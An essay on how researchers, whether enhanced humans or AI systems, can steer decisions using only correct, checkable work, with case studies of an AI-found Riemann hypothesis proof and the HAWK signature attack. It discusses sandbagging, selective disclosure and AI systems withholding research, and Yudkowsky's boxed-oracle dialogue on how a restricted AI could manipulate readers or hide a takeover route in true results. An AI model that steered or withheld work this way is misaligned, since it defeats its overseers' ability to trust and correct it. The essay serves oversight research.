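# How researchers can steer outcomes by choosing which checkable work to produce

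## Why limit enhanced researchers to work that others can check, and what does checking leave free?

People who rely on research can often check it even when they could not have done it themselves. Checking protects them against false results, but the researcher still influences which results they get by choosing which questions to take up, which tests to run, what to report and how to word it, all without writing anything untrue. Economists, voting theorists and philosophers of science have each studied parts of this influence. It also matters in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing disasters, because some writers there hope to make human researchers far more intelligent than anyone is today. One way to stay safe around these enhanced researchers would be to accept from them only work that ordinary people can verify.

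### What the enhancement is for

Human intelligence enhancement, or amplification, covers any method of making living or future people more intelligent than they would otherwise be. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) sets the goal of producing many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above the mean. About one person in a trillion would be that intelligent, and only a little over a hundred billion people have ever lived. Benson-Tilsen expects to reach this goal through germline engineering, which would mean making a baby from a cell whose genome carries many variants associated with high IQ. Biologists do not yet know how to give such a cell the chemical markings it needs to develop healthily, and the baby would then have to grow up. Editing genes in adult brains would avoid that wait, but Benson-Tilsen's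 optimistic upper limit for the gain is two or three standard deviations. Nobody has yet produced an enhanced researcher by any of these methods, so what follows about how such people would behave is argument and analogy.

The alignment problem is the problem of getting an AI much smarter than people to pursue aims that people would endorse. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think it is solvable in principle but far out of reach in practice. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, they argue that when today's researchers think they have a solution, they can't be relied on to actually have one. Alchemists had the same problem with making gold. Scientists usually overcome this by learning from failed attempts, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a failed attempt to align a superintelligence would kill everyone,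 leaving no one to learn from it. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalizing, and might stop being systematically overconfident about unfamiliar problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares oppose handing the work to AI. They argue that an AI able to solve the problem would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could tell whether its proposal was safe. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is much more hopeful about automation. He treats enhanced human labour as the option if neither ordinary humans nor AI systems at the level of top human experts are enough.

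Either way, the plan is slow. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it cannot be carried out during an AI race, and that AI companies have to shut down first to give enhanced researchers years or decades. *New cause area* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly answers the objection about timing by saying that a pause is the top priority and that enhancement is the way out that a pause would eventually need.

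### Would enhanced people want what everyone else wants?

Yudkowsky and Soares think enhanced researchers could mostly be trusted. An enhanced human would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as other people, whereas an AI trained to sound human has neither. The researchers would need only enough extra ability to work out how to build an aligned AI, so they would not have to keep their character intact while growing into minds millions of times larger. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a companion page to If Anyone Builds It, adds that some very smart people are very altruistic, and that humans have some chance of telling the kind ones from the somewhat sociopathic ones. Carlsmith likewise thinks enhancing humans might bring human-like values by default, whereas an AI developer would have to learn how to instil them.

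Any group of people who work for others can run into principal-agent problems, which arise when someone acts on another's behalf but has their own interests and knows more about the job. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that these problems matter far more in a group tasked with creating superintelligence, and that it is entirely reasonable to worry about a power grab. They expect the problems to be tractable as long as the people start out visibly altruistic, the enhancement goes slowly, and the institution around them has well-designed incentives.

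Benson-Tilsen favours enhancement but wrote the longest list of reasons for caution, *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), as an exercise in doubting the case for it. Benson-Tilsen disowns many of the items as stated, though some give real pause. The item most relevant to checking is that very intelligent people would fall outside the range that society has learned to deal with. Parents and teachers would be worse at instilling values in them. Colleagues would be worse at understanding their work and at noticing when they were mistaken, overconfident or lying. Other items concern who the enhanced people would be. The first to use a controversial technology may be those most inclined to ignore reasons against it, and a person who is always the cleverest in the room may stop taking correction. Members of a close-knit early cohort might fail to catch each other's mistakes because they share the same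 blind spots. Enhancement might also increase intelligence without wisdom, since the available methods raise what IQ tests measure. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a three-year-old suddenly getting an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that, of the enhancement methods in the 2024 overview, brain emulation (running a scanned brain as software) has by far the highest risk of distorting values. The deep brain structures that carry much of what a person cares about are harder to model than the cortex, and engineers would fill many gaps in the model with whatever happened to work.

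Part of the disagreement is about who gets enhanced. Yudkowsky and Soares picture a chosen team, while Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone can have the technology, on the grounds that restricting it would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) also gives a safety argument for wide access, which is that a minority with sole access might drift away from everyone else's morals, while general access also strengthens the majority that restrains deviants. Germline enhancement is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky and Soares's first condition, because an embryo has no record of altruism to examine. An institution could still choose among the enhanced people once they grew up, but they would have no earlier, unenhanced self to compare them with.

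Choosing whom to enhance is hard, even among adults. The LessWrong post *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests picking people with long careers of helping others and good reports from friends and relatives, but admits that this still depends on trusting someone to be good. A commenter would rather look for a history of keeping promises even when that required personal sacrifice. The commenter argues that kindness without a commitment to the people now alive could turn, in a far more capable mind, into a utilitarianism that prefers to use the world's resources for new and happier beings. The post's author doubts this, because killing people is not kind to most of them.

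Yudkowsky and Soares seem right that a modestly enhanced human is a much smaller gamble than an AI whose drives nobody understands. But they consider such an AI lethal, so enhanced researchers could be much safer and still cause the sort of trouble people already have with their lawyers and builders. The people relying on these researchers would also find it unusually hard to follow what they are doing.

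### Checking the work instead of the worker

Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output, such as a piece of research, from evaluating the process that produced it, which includes the researcher. Real evaluations nearly always do both. A hospital, for example, looks at a surgeon's results as well as their training and references. The dispute above is entirely about the researcher, and if Benson-Tilsen's worry is sound, judgements about the researcher get worse as the researcher gets cleverer.

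Under the proposal, the overseer (the person or body that checks the work and acts on it) accepts from an enhanced researcher only what unenhanced people can verify for themselves. Nobody then has to decide whether the researcher is honest, because a false result fails the check whatever the motive behind it. But a lot of useful work is hard to check this way. Carlsmith puts mathematics and the experimental sciences among the fields where evaluation works well, and philosophy and forecasting the far future among those where people can do little more than think about the question.

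Where the rule does fit, it can be extremely strong. On November 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI system Claude. The proof took the form of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Nobody could have read it in a day. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. They had confirmed four things:

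1. The formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, was the right one.
2. The code compiled, and dozens of people got the same result from it.
3. The theorem that the code proved was exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

No one needed to trust Alpöge or Claude at any point. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so even malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered with the check.

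All four of these test correctness, but "checked" can also mean two other things, and people easily confuse the three meanings. A correctness check, such as running a proof checker or repeating an experiment, establishes only that the submitted result is true or valid. An overseer needs a separate value check to find out whether the result serves the overseer's own aims better than other work would have, and a search for omissions to find out whether anything relevant is missing.

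*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the certified proof is almost unreadable to humans. Alpöge had joked that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then put it at 60,000 and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. The certificate shows that the proof is correct, but mathematicians want a proof partly for what it can teach them, and the certificate doesn't help with that. Nor could the same four tests have detected whether a shorter proof had been withheld. This hardly mattered here, because mathematicians had wanted this theorem for more than a century and a half and its value was never in question. An overseer loses that assurance when the researcher chooses which theorem to prove.

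Correctness is easier to check than usefulness or completeness. To test whether a result is correct, the overseer compares it with a fixed standard and has everything needed for the comparison. To test whether it is the most useful result, or whether something is missing, the overseer has to compare it with work they can't see, such as questions nobody took up, experiments somebody could have run, and findings that were never reported. An overseer who is about as able as the researcher can guess at these, but a much less able one mostly can't, so the more the enhancement succeeds, the weaker these checks become.

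*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that do safety research. It contrasts crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, with fuzzy ones that lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. On others, human judgement is systematically wrong, and the paper includes steering a body of research among these. Steering requires someone to assess whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the whole is broad enough, which is also true when the researchers are human.

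### Five ways to steer with true results

An enhanced researcher whose work must pass a correctness check keeps at least five kinds of influence.

1. *Problem selection* is deciding which questions to work on and which to leave alone. If a small-town newspaper has one investigative reporter and she spends the year on the school board, it will print nothing about the water company.
2. *Choice of investigation* is deciding which test or study to run on a given question, before anyone knows the result. A landlord who would like a flat to come out as quiet can measure the noise early on a Sunday, and can even write the day and the hour on the form.
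3. *Selective disclosure* is reporting some true results and withholding others. A job applicant gives the names of two former managers who liked him and leaves out the third.
4. *Order and wording* is the arrangement and phrasing of findings that are all correct. A mechanic who tells a driver that the brake pads are four-fifths gone will probably sell a repair. "Good for another five thousand miles" may describe the same pads and probably won't.
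5. *Selective effort*, which AI researchers call sandbagging, is deliberately doing worse on some tasks than one could while appearing to try. A teenager who hates ironing scorches a shirt, and nobody asks him again.

A fact-checker would find no error in any of these examples. The newspaper's articles and the noise reading are accurate, the two managers meant what they said, and the pads are as worn as the mechanic reports. Selective effort comes closest to a lie, because it works only as long as others believe the person was trying. But the researcher need not claim to be trying, and a weak but valid result or an honest "no proof found" contains nothing false. Checkers can reject bad work that they receive, but they can't evaluate work that is never submitted. Carlsmith raises the same possibility about AI systems that secretly work against their developers. Such a system may hold back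 good research that it is able to do, even if the developers can tell good research from bad.

The five choices often occur together in work that looks mechanical. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which a program probes an AI system for bad behaviour. Somebody or something has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the test environment, and how to interpret and present the results. Most of these decisions are on the list above, and an overseer who reruns the test exactly as described will confirm the result without reconsidering any of them.

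Bowkis and colleagues describe how sound papers can lead to a bad outcome even when no one is scheming. They imagine ten papers on whether a new AI system is covertly pursuing its own aims. Each gives evidence that it is not, but all rest on the same theory of how such systems behave. A human researcher who favored that theory would write the same ten papers. A reader who counts them as independent evidence will be much too confident, even if no single paper is wrong.

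Researchers' tastes can also shape which questions whole fields work on. Benson-Tilsen guesses that very smart people lean towards work that is individualistic, technical, ambitious and full of puzzles, and that this would draw many enhanced people into research on building more capable AI, which Benson-Tilsen considers the most dangerous thing they could work on. Money and status also draw people there. The evidence is little more than the observation that clever people already go into that research, but this could happen without ill will from anyone. To an overseer, a researcher who avoids a question because it is dull looks the same as one who avoids it because the answer would be inconvenient. Yudkowsky and Soares's first safeguard, choosing people who are visibly altruistic, is relevant only to the second kind, because a researcher who finds a question dull could pass any test of character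 and still leave it unanswered.

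## What is left to steer if researchers only prove theorems that others have chosen?

An overseer who distrusts a researcher's choice of questions can take that choice away. This can go furthest in mathematics, where other people can write down the theorem, the researcher looks for a proof, and a computer checks it. Eliezer Yudkowsky took this idea to its limit in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue about AI on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. The prover in the dialogue is a machine, but the final arrangement would work the same way with an enhanced researcher instead.

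### From free answers to a single yes or no

Alice, one of the two speakers, wants an AI that only answers questions, because that sounds far safer to her than one that acts in the world. Bob replies that such an AI is still only as safe as its goals, and that the restriction gives up a lot, because an AI that could act might protect people from later, hostile AIs. An AI that only answers questions could hardly do that, except by explaining how to build one that acts. Alice then proposes sealing the machine in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob points out that it can still manipulate whoever reads the answers. So she proposes limiting the answers to a few bits (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice) and controlling when they arrive, so that the AI can't use their timing to send a message.

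Bob doubts that anyone could do something interesting with so little. Alice suggests asking which of two policies would better get the world out of its trouble with AI. The answer takes one bit, but people can check it only by following the policy and seeing what happens. If the machine has the wrong aims, it can name the policy that leads towards a hostile AI.

Alice's last proposal is to ask only for proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. The theorems are stated in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a system of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of mathematics. A verifier checks each proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 otherwise, and then thermite destroys the verifier. No person ever sees the proof. Bob agrees that this might work, but says it is now useless.

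The policy question and the theorem both get a one-bit answer, but the theorem is safer because the machine can get a 1 only by supplying a valid proof, whereas it can give either answer to the policy question at will. A false statement has no valid proof if the axioms are sound, so as long as the verifier also has no bugs, the machine can't deliver a false theorem, though it can fail to deliver a true one. Verifiers can now be very reliable. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, two of the programs that checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

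A 0 is much harder to interpret. The theorem may be false, or it may be one of the statements that ZF can neither prove nor refute. A proof may also exist that the prover couldn't find, or that it found and withheld, and an overseer can't easily tell withholding from honest failure. A careful overseer therefore acts on a 1 and draws no conclusion from a 0. If an overseer takes a 0 to mean that the theorem is probably false, the prover can mislead them by withholding a proof.

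### How much does a list of theorems add?

If the overseer names one theorem and the prover can prove it, the prover chooses only whether to give a proof, which is at most one bit. If the theorem is false or too hard, the prover has no choice. If the overseer instead accepts a proof of any one of N theorems, all within the prover's reach, the prover has N possible answers. Choosing one takes log₂ N bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single it out. Proving nothing is one more possible answer, which hardly matters when the list is long.

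An overseer may prefer to accept every proof that researchers submit. Each of the N theorems is then either proved or unproved, so there are 2^N possible patterns, which can carry N bits of information.

| Theorems on the list (N) | Prover returns one proof | Prover returns any selection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 1,024 bits |
| 1,000,000 | about 20 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

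These are all upper limits, and those in the last column apply even to a prover with no influence over which theorems are listed. An overseer who gives the strictest version of the box 1,024 theorems, one after another, opens a channel of up to 1,024 bits, slightly less than an ordinary text message holds.

If the prover may suggest theorems, its choices aren't limited to a fixed list. A statement of 1,000 characters in a 64-symbol alphabet could carry up to 6,000 bits, though most such strings aren't grammatical, let alone true. Alice proposes letting the machine suggest theorems, and Bob objects to this more strongly than to anything else about the box. An AI that outlines a framework for building AI, and proves something about it, might hide a trick in the framework that lets it take over, even though everything it proved is true.

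Researchers also have more room to steer outcomes when people read their proofs, even if others chose the theorem. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis was followed five days later by a 76,000-line version. Both passed the checks that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein describes in his running account, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). The lengths differ by a factor of more than two hundred, so a prover still has a great deal of freedom in how to reach a fixed conclusion.

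Bits measure how many options the prover has, which is a poor guide to how much damage any of them would cause. The harm depends on what people would do with each proof. A list of a million lemmas about knots gives the prover about 20 bits of choice, but the overseer can lose no more than the difference between the most and least useful lemmas. A list of two theorems gives the prover only one bit, but it is far more dangerous if one of the proofs would show how to break a cipher that banks rely on.

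### Is the strict version good for anything?

Alice protests that the box could take mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob answers from the experience of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. He says its researchers very rarely knew exactly which theorem they wanted but not whether it was true, and never for more than about seven days at a time. If MIRI had owned the box all along, he says, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead and MIRI's own would be ahead by a week or a month, because most of its work is thinking up the theorems. The notes under the dialogue advise anyone who proposes a restricted AI to say exactly how they would use it to save the world, and predict that most such plans will turn out to be either not very safe or not very useful.

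A comment on Arbital suggests that the box can do more than Bob allows. Suppose people want a design that meets a precise specification, and they can write any such design as a string of 1s and 0s. They ask for a proof that some satisfying design begins with 1. If they don't get one, they ask for the same proof with 0. They then work out each later digit the same way, keeping the digits they already have. A thousand-digit design takes at most two thousand questions, and people can check the finished design against the specification.

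This works if the prover always tries its best, but according to the comment, an AI that sometimes declines to answer can cause trouble. Where both digits would work, the prover can make the overseer move on to 0 by staying silent about 1, and so can choose which of the satisfying designs people end up with. The overseer could prevent this by demanding, at each digit, a proof either that some satisfying design continues with 1 or that none does, and by always taking the 1 where possible. The prover could then stall but not influence which design is chosen. However, a proof that no satisfying design continues with 1 can be far too long to write down, and this method always selects the satisfying design that is largest when read as a number, whether or not it is the best.

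Outsiders can't check Bob's estimate for MIRI. But Alice's example of a question for the box, whether ZF proves the Riemann hypothesis, now has an answer.

### What did the Riemann hypothesis change?

The proof of November 2026 is a good test because other people had chosen the theorem. Its formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, when the proof appeared. Unlike with Alice's box, everyone can read the proof.

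Within mathematics, a bare 1 would have been quite valuable. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", all of which became unconditional at once. But Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. They were hoping a proof would bring new ideas. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that people prize such problems partly because a solution should need a new type of mathematics, or a new link between distant areas. Alice's thermite would have destroyed those ideas. Even with the text of the proof, extracting them is slow. Rubinstein wrote a working guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, and its 265-page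 draft of November 22 reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright.

Outside mathematics, many people first asked about encryption, since the hypothesis concerns prime numbers and some encryption systems use large primes. In Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026), Sophie Schmieg answers that the proof means nothing at all for cryptography. To make a key for RSA, a widely used system, a computer picks large numbers at random until it finds a prime. How long this takes depends on how common primes are, which mathematicians have known since they proved the prime number theorem in 1896. Near a number x, about one number in ln x is prime, or about one in 710 for numbers of 1,024 binary digits. The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the true count of primes strays from the estimate, but making keys doesn't require that limit.

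Yates doesn't expect the proof to change many people's lives or to bring a new technology soon. He compares it to knowing the structure of the atom before anyone had nuclear power, so the uses may come later. That is fair, and two weeks is far too short to rule that out. Still, the expected delay supports Bob, who denied only that the box's general advances in mathematics would help in time with the problem he was worried about.

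The proof did cause a stir among people who worry about AI, but their concern was Claude's role in it and had little to do with primes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as writing that, over three decades, this was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind it to work for anything "you can definitely test", including building better AI. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that powerful AI must now be close but not that disaster has become more likely. Snider thinks it is lucky that superhuman research ability came before broad autonomy in the real world.

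People can learn a lot about a prover from its proof, even if they learn nothing new about the theorem. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A prover who wanted people to keep expecting it that late would have had a reason to return no proof.

Other checkable work from the same weeks had more practical consequences. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal, describes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that urged government agencies and businesses to move to stronger encryption immediately. AI companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current systems. Government agencies added that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to cryptography. People can often check such a weakness about as firmly as a proof by carrying out the attack on a test system. Bob's objection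 therefore seems right about famous theorems, and about fields like MIRI's where nobody has yet found the right question. But it doesn't show that checkable work is useless in general, because such work can be valuable if the people who set the question already know what they need.

When the people choosing the theorems don't know what to ask, they will be tempted to let the prover set the questions too. Less than a week after the proof, a colleague of the mathematician Olle Häggström argued that AI lacks real creativity because no AI has ever come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, dismisses this as moving the goalposts. Whether or not machines lack this creativity, nobody would expect an enhanced human to be good at proofs but hopeless at questions. If Bob is right that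 most of the value lies in the questions, letting such a person only prove other people's theorems would waste most of the benefit of the enhancement.

### Research that neither proof nor experiment can settle

A looser rule would let researchers submit anything that people can check by proof or experiment. It would still exclude what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which he defines by the tools people have for judging it. Some work can be judged by a number, such as how well a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, the questions are fuzzier, such as whether an experiment was good and what should come next, but people can make predictions and test them. With conceptual research, people can only think and argue, and they don't get a result afterwards that shows who was right.

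Whether work counts as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense doesn't depend on the kind of thinking behind it. Relativity was a conceptual leap, but it doesn't count because it made predictions that astronomers could test. Work can also change category. Early proposals for using AI systems to help supervise other AI systems were pure argument when they came out, but researchers can now test many of them.

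One commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks he underrates how much ordinary science depends on conceptual work. The commenter had looked up how long brain cells take to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between them, and found figures of about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the two experiments would confirm both figures, but the commenter attributed the discrepancy to a hidden assumption about what one experiment measured. The shorter figure may be the time the chemical takes to clear the gap between the cells, rather than the time the cells take to absorb it. Carlsmith replied that somebody has to think of this, but that once they have, an experiment can probably test it.

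The commenter was more worried about researchers judging whether a paper is missing something. If a researcher names something missing, people can usually check, but they can't check a claim that nothing is missing. This example from ordinary biology has the same asymmetry as Alice's box, where a 1 comes with a guarantee and a 0 could mean almost anything.

In AI alignment, the excluded work would be large and important. It includes describing how AI systems might become dangerous before anyone can test the description, defining vague notions such as agency precisely, and choosing an overall strategy. It also includes much of the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Experiments can provide evidence for a safety case, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

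Carlsmith assumes that people will need more conceptual research to build a safe superintelligence. He is cautiously optimistic about a nearer goal, an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. He thinks reaching it may not require any major advance that people can't test, and that a large amount of checkable research could improve the methods for judging research that is harder to check. If so, enhanced researchers who hand in only checkable work would remain useful for much of the way to that goal. But their unenhanced overseers would still have to set the overall strategy, even though they wanted help because the problem was too hard for them.

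### Could specifications cover most of what matters?

A more hopeful answer is that formal proof could affect practical life much more than mathematicians' theorems do. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this case in *Provably safe systems* (2023), before provers were good enough to try it. They start from the fact that no intelligence, however great, can prove a falsehood. In their scheme, people write a specification, a formal statement of what a program must and must not do, and AI writes the program together with a proof that it meets the specification. People also keep control of the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of code, and secure hardware runs only programs that come with a valid proof.

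This partly meets Bob's objection, because here people often do know which theorem they want. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A proof of that would be far more useful to a hospital than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Tegmark and Omohundro also want proofs for private messaging, cryptocurrencies and critical infrastructure. They thought these easier specifications were worth having even though nobody yet knew how to write "don't harm humans" as one.

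Their forecast about provers has held up well. In 2023 they cited a system that proved 82.6% of the theorems in one standard collection, and they suspected that the field was on the eve of a revolution. In October 2026, Williams reports, OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once, and the Riemann hypothesis followed a month later. Yates suggests that producing mathematics may soon stop being much of a bottleneck.

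Writing the specification is now the harder part. Carlsmith, in 2025, treated formal methods as less central to alignment research than experiments. When such research uses mathematics, he thinks the main contribution is usually capturing something important in the formal system, and no proof checker can confirm that. No one has a specification for steering a body of research well either, which is one of the fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

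Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is needed everywhere. A computer has only finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it. This holds for a machine that people have modelled exactly. But a proof about the hospital's computers doesn't cover the nurse who gives a caller her password, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to persuade, bribe and blackmail people. They also list the formal modelling of physical hardware as an open challenge. A specification may also not mean what its readers think it means.

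Even a correct specification leaves the prover some choice. For example, a computer that lets nobody in satisfies the rule about credentials. People would notice this and add another rule, but programs that obey every written rule can still differ in cost, speed, how easily people can repair them and whose work they make easier. The prover chooses among these programs, as it could among the satisfying designs in Alice's box. Tegmark and Omohundro would have AI help people write the specifications so that they leave out nothing they want. This help is sensible because people forget things, but an enhanced researcher who helps draft a specification is also suggesting theorems, and Bob's worst fears began when Alice asked whether the machine could do that.

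## How much can the choice of problems decide?

Outside mathematics, people rarely have the right question ready, so an able researcher usually has a large say in what gets worked on. That matters because solving one problem makes the work that builds on it easier. Once someone has found a cheap membrane for one kind of battery, engineers can build better cells of that kind, companies can price them, and students can write theses on them. A rival technology that still lacks its membrane now looks expensive by comparison, though its cost hasn't changed. A run of correct results can put a technology, a technical standard or a policy ahead of its competitors in this way, and every result will pass a correctness check.

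### Three problems out of nine

Suppose a ministry has to choose one way of storing electricity for the winter and will take the cheapest. Pumping water uphill costs 110 a unit, batteries 120 and hydrogen 130. Each technology has three open problems. Solving one lowers the cost by 5 for pumped water, 12 for batteries and 20 for hydrogen, but the ministry doesn't know these savings in advance. A research team has time to solve any three of the nine problems, and nobody else can solve any.

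| Problems the team solves | Pumped water | Batteries | Hydrogen | Ministry's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 120 | 130 | Pumped water |
| Three on batteries | 110 | 84 | 130 | Batteries |
| Three on hydrogen | 110 | 120 | 70 | Hydrogen |
| Three on pumped water | 95 | 120 | 130 | Pumped water |
| One on each | 105 | 108 | 110 | Pumped water |

All nine solutions are useful, and the team can get the ministry to build either batteries or hydrogen just by choosing which problems to work on. If the ministry builds batteries, it saves 26 a unit and has good reason to be pleased. It could have saved 40 with hydrogen, but it would only find that out if somebody solved the hydrogen problems.

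There are 84 ways to pick three problems from nine. Of these, 19 lead the ministry to choose batteries, 19 hydrogen and 46 pumped water, which was the cheapest to begin with. More than half of those 46 take one problem from each technology. Such a programme saves the ministry only 5 and leaves the old choice in place, even though it looks like the fairest possible. A team that secretly preferred pumped water could therefore favour it by treating all three technologies equally.

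Choosing problems decides the outcome only when the options are close enough for a few results to reorder them. If hydrogen started at 200, solving all three of its problems would bring it down to 140, and the ministry would still ignore it. But the example stops after one decision, and in practice the first three results can affect research long after the team has moved on. A ministry that picks batteries will build battery factories and train battery engineers, and next year most of the problems that anyone will pay to solve will be about batteries.

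### How one attack took HAWK out of a competition

Results can also weaken the case for an option, as happened publicly in July 2026 to a digital signature scheme called HAWK. Signature schemes let a browser check that it is connected to the real website. A large enough quantum computer could forge most of the signatures in use today, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs public competitions to find replacements. It called for additional signature schemes in 2022, and NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists the nine that were left in May 2026. According to *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026), a report on PostQuantum.com, the nine came from four families of mathematics, and HAWK was the only one built on lattices.

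A lattice is a regular grid of points. In the full-size versions of HAWK, the grid lies in a space with more than a thousand dimensions. HAWK disguises a very simple lattice by transforming it. The disguised lattice is the public key, which anyone may see, and the transformation is the secret key, which its owner uses to sign. In symbols, the secret key is a matrix B and the public key is Q = B\*B, where B\* is B flipped across its diagonal with each entry replaced by its complex conjugate. An attacker can forge signatures just as well with any matrix B′ that satisfies B′\*B′ = Q, even if it isn't B.

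Van Gent and Pulles had already worked out most of an attack. In *HAWK* (2025), they showed that an attacker who knew an unusual symmetry of the lattice could replace the problem with one about a lattice at most half the size, but they didn't know how to find such a symmetry. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found one.

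The mathematics is in Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. Earlier attacks of this type had all used complex conjugation, a symmetry of the number system that HAWK is built on. Claude's attack uses a different symmetry of the same number system, and goes in three steps:

1. From the public key alone, the attacker computes a new lattice, which has half as many dimensions as the lattice behind the key. One of its shortest vectors encodes the missing symmetry.
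2. The attacker searches for the shortest vectors. This is the expensive step.
3. The attacker picks out the right vector with a simple test and uses van Gent and Pulles's method to turn it into a working key.

For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, the estimated work needed for the attack fell from 2^150 basic operations to 2^108, a factor of about four trillion. The attack is still far beyond the capacity of any existing computer.

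HAWK's designers had also published a miniature version, HAWK-256, for people to practise on, which made the result unusually easy to check. Anthropic released a program that takes a HAWK-256 public key, runs for a few hours on one large server and produces a secret key. The program then signs a message with that key and confirms that HAWK's own reference software accepts the signature. Sceptics can test the program on a new key they generate themselves. Nobody can run the attack on the full-size versions, so the claim about those depends on a mathematical proof, which the HAWK team reviewed.

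Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage fees. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management.

Anthropic showed HAWK's designers the attack in June and published it on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day. According to The Hacker News (2026), they could have repaired the scheme, for instance by doubling its parameters, but withdrew it because the repaired version would no longer have been competitive. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that HAWK wasn't completely broken, but that the team had gone a step too far in pushing the design towards maximum efficiency.

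HAWK, like the ministry's batteries, was already close enough to its rivals for one result to matter. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells quantum-security services, highlighted a remark from the mailing list where the attack appeared, which said that the largest version of HAWK needed about as much space for its key and signature as a scheme NIST had already standardised.

The other eight candidates stayed in, leaving three families of mathematics instead of four. The attack doesn't work on them, but that is no evidence that they are stronger than HAWK was. All nine had passed two rounds of expert review. Four of the eight (UOV, MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA) are variations on a single design, so an equally good attack on their shared design might have removed all four. If all nine had had a flaw as bad as HAWK's, a researcher who examined eight of them but not the ninth would have picked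 the winner while publishing only correct attacks.

Accepting only checkable work makes this worse. Anyone can check an attack by running it, but cryptographers have no comparable way to certify that a practical scheme like these has no attack. They gain confidence in a scheme when skilled people try to break it and fail. An overseer who accepts only checkable results will therefore learn about the flaws that people find, but won't be able to tell a scheme that survived a year of superhuman effort from one that nobody examined.

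This problem predates AI. Anthropic points out that SIKE, a candidate in NIST's earlier competition, turned out to be completely breakable in an hour on a laptop. These competitions exist to find such flaws, and losing HAWK before anyone depended on it was a good outcome. The difference is that one organisation could now pick a target and have a serious result within the week.

### Why was HAWK the target?

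Anthropic doesn't explain why it picked HAWK, but for public reasons HAWK would have been among the top few choices for a cryptographer looking for a promising project that spring. NIST had encouraged more analysis of the problem that HAWK's security depends on. *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), Preuß Mattsson's post to NIST's mailing list, quotes the agency as saying that the main challenge for HAWK and SQIsign would be a fuller understanding of their relatively novel assumptions. Van Gent and Pulles had identified the missing step, and the practice version gave attackers a target they could break.

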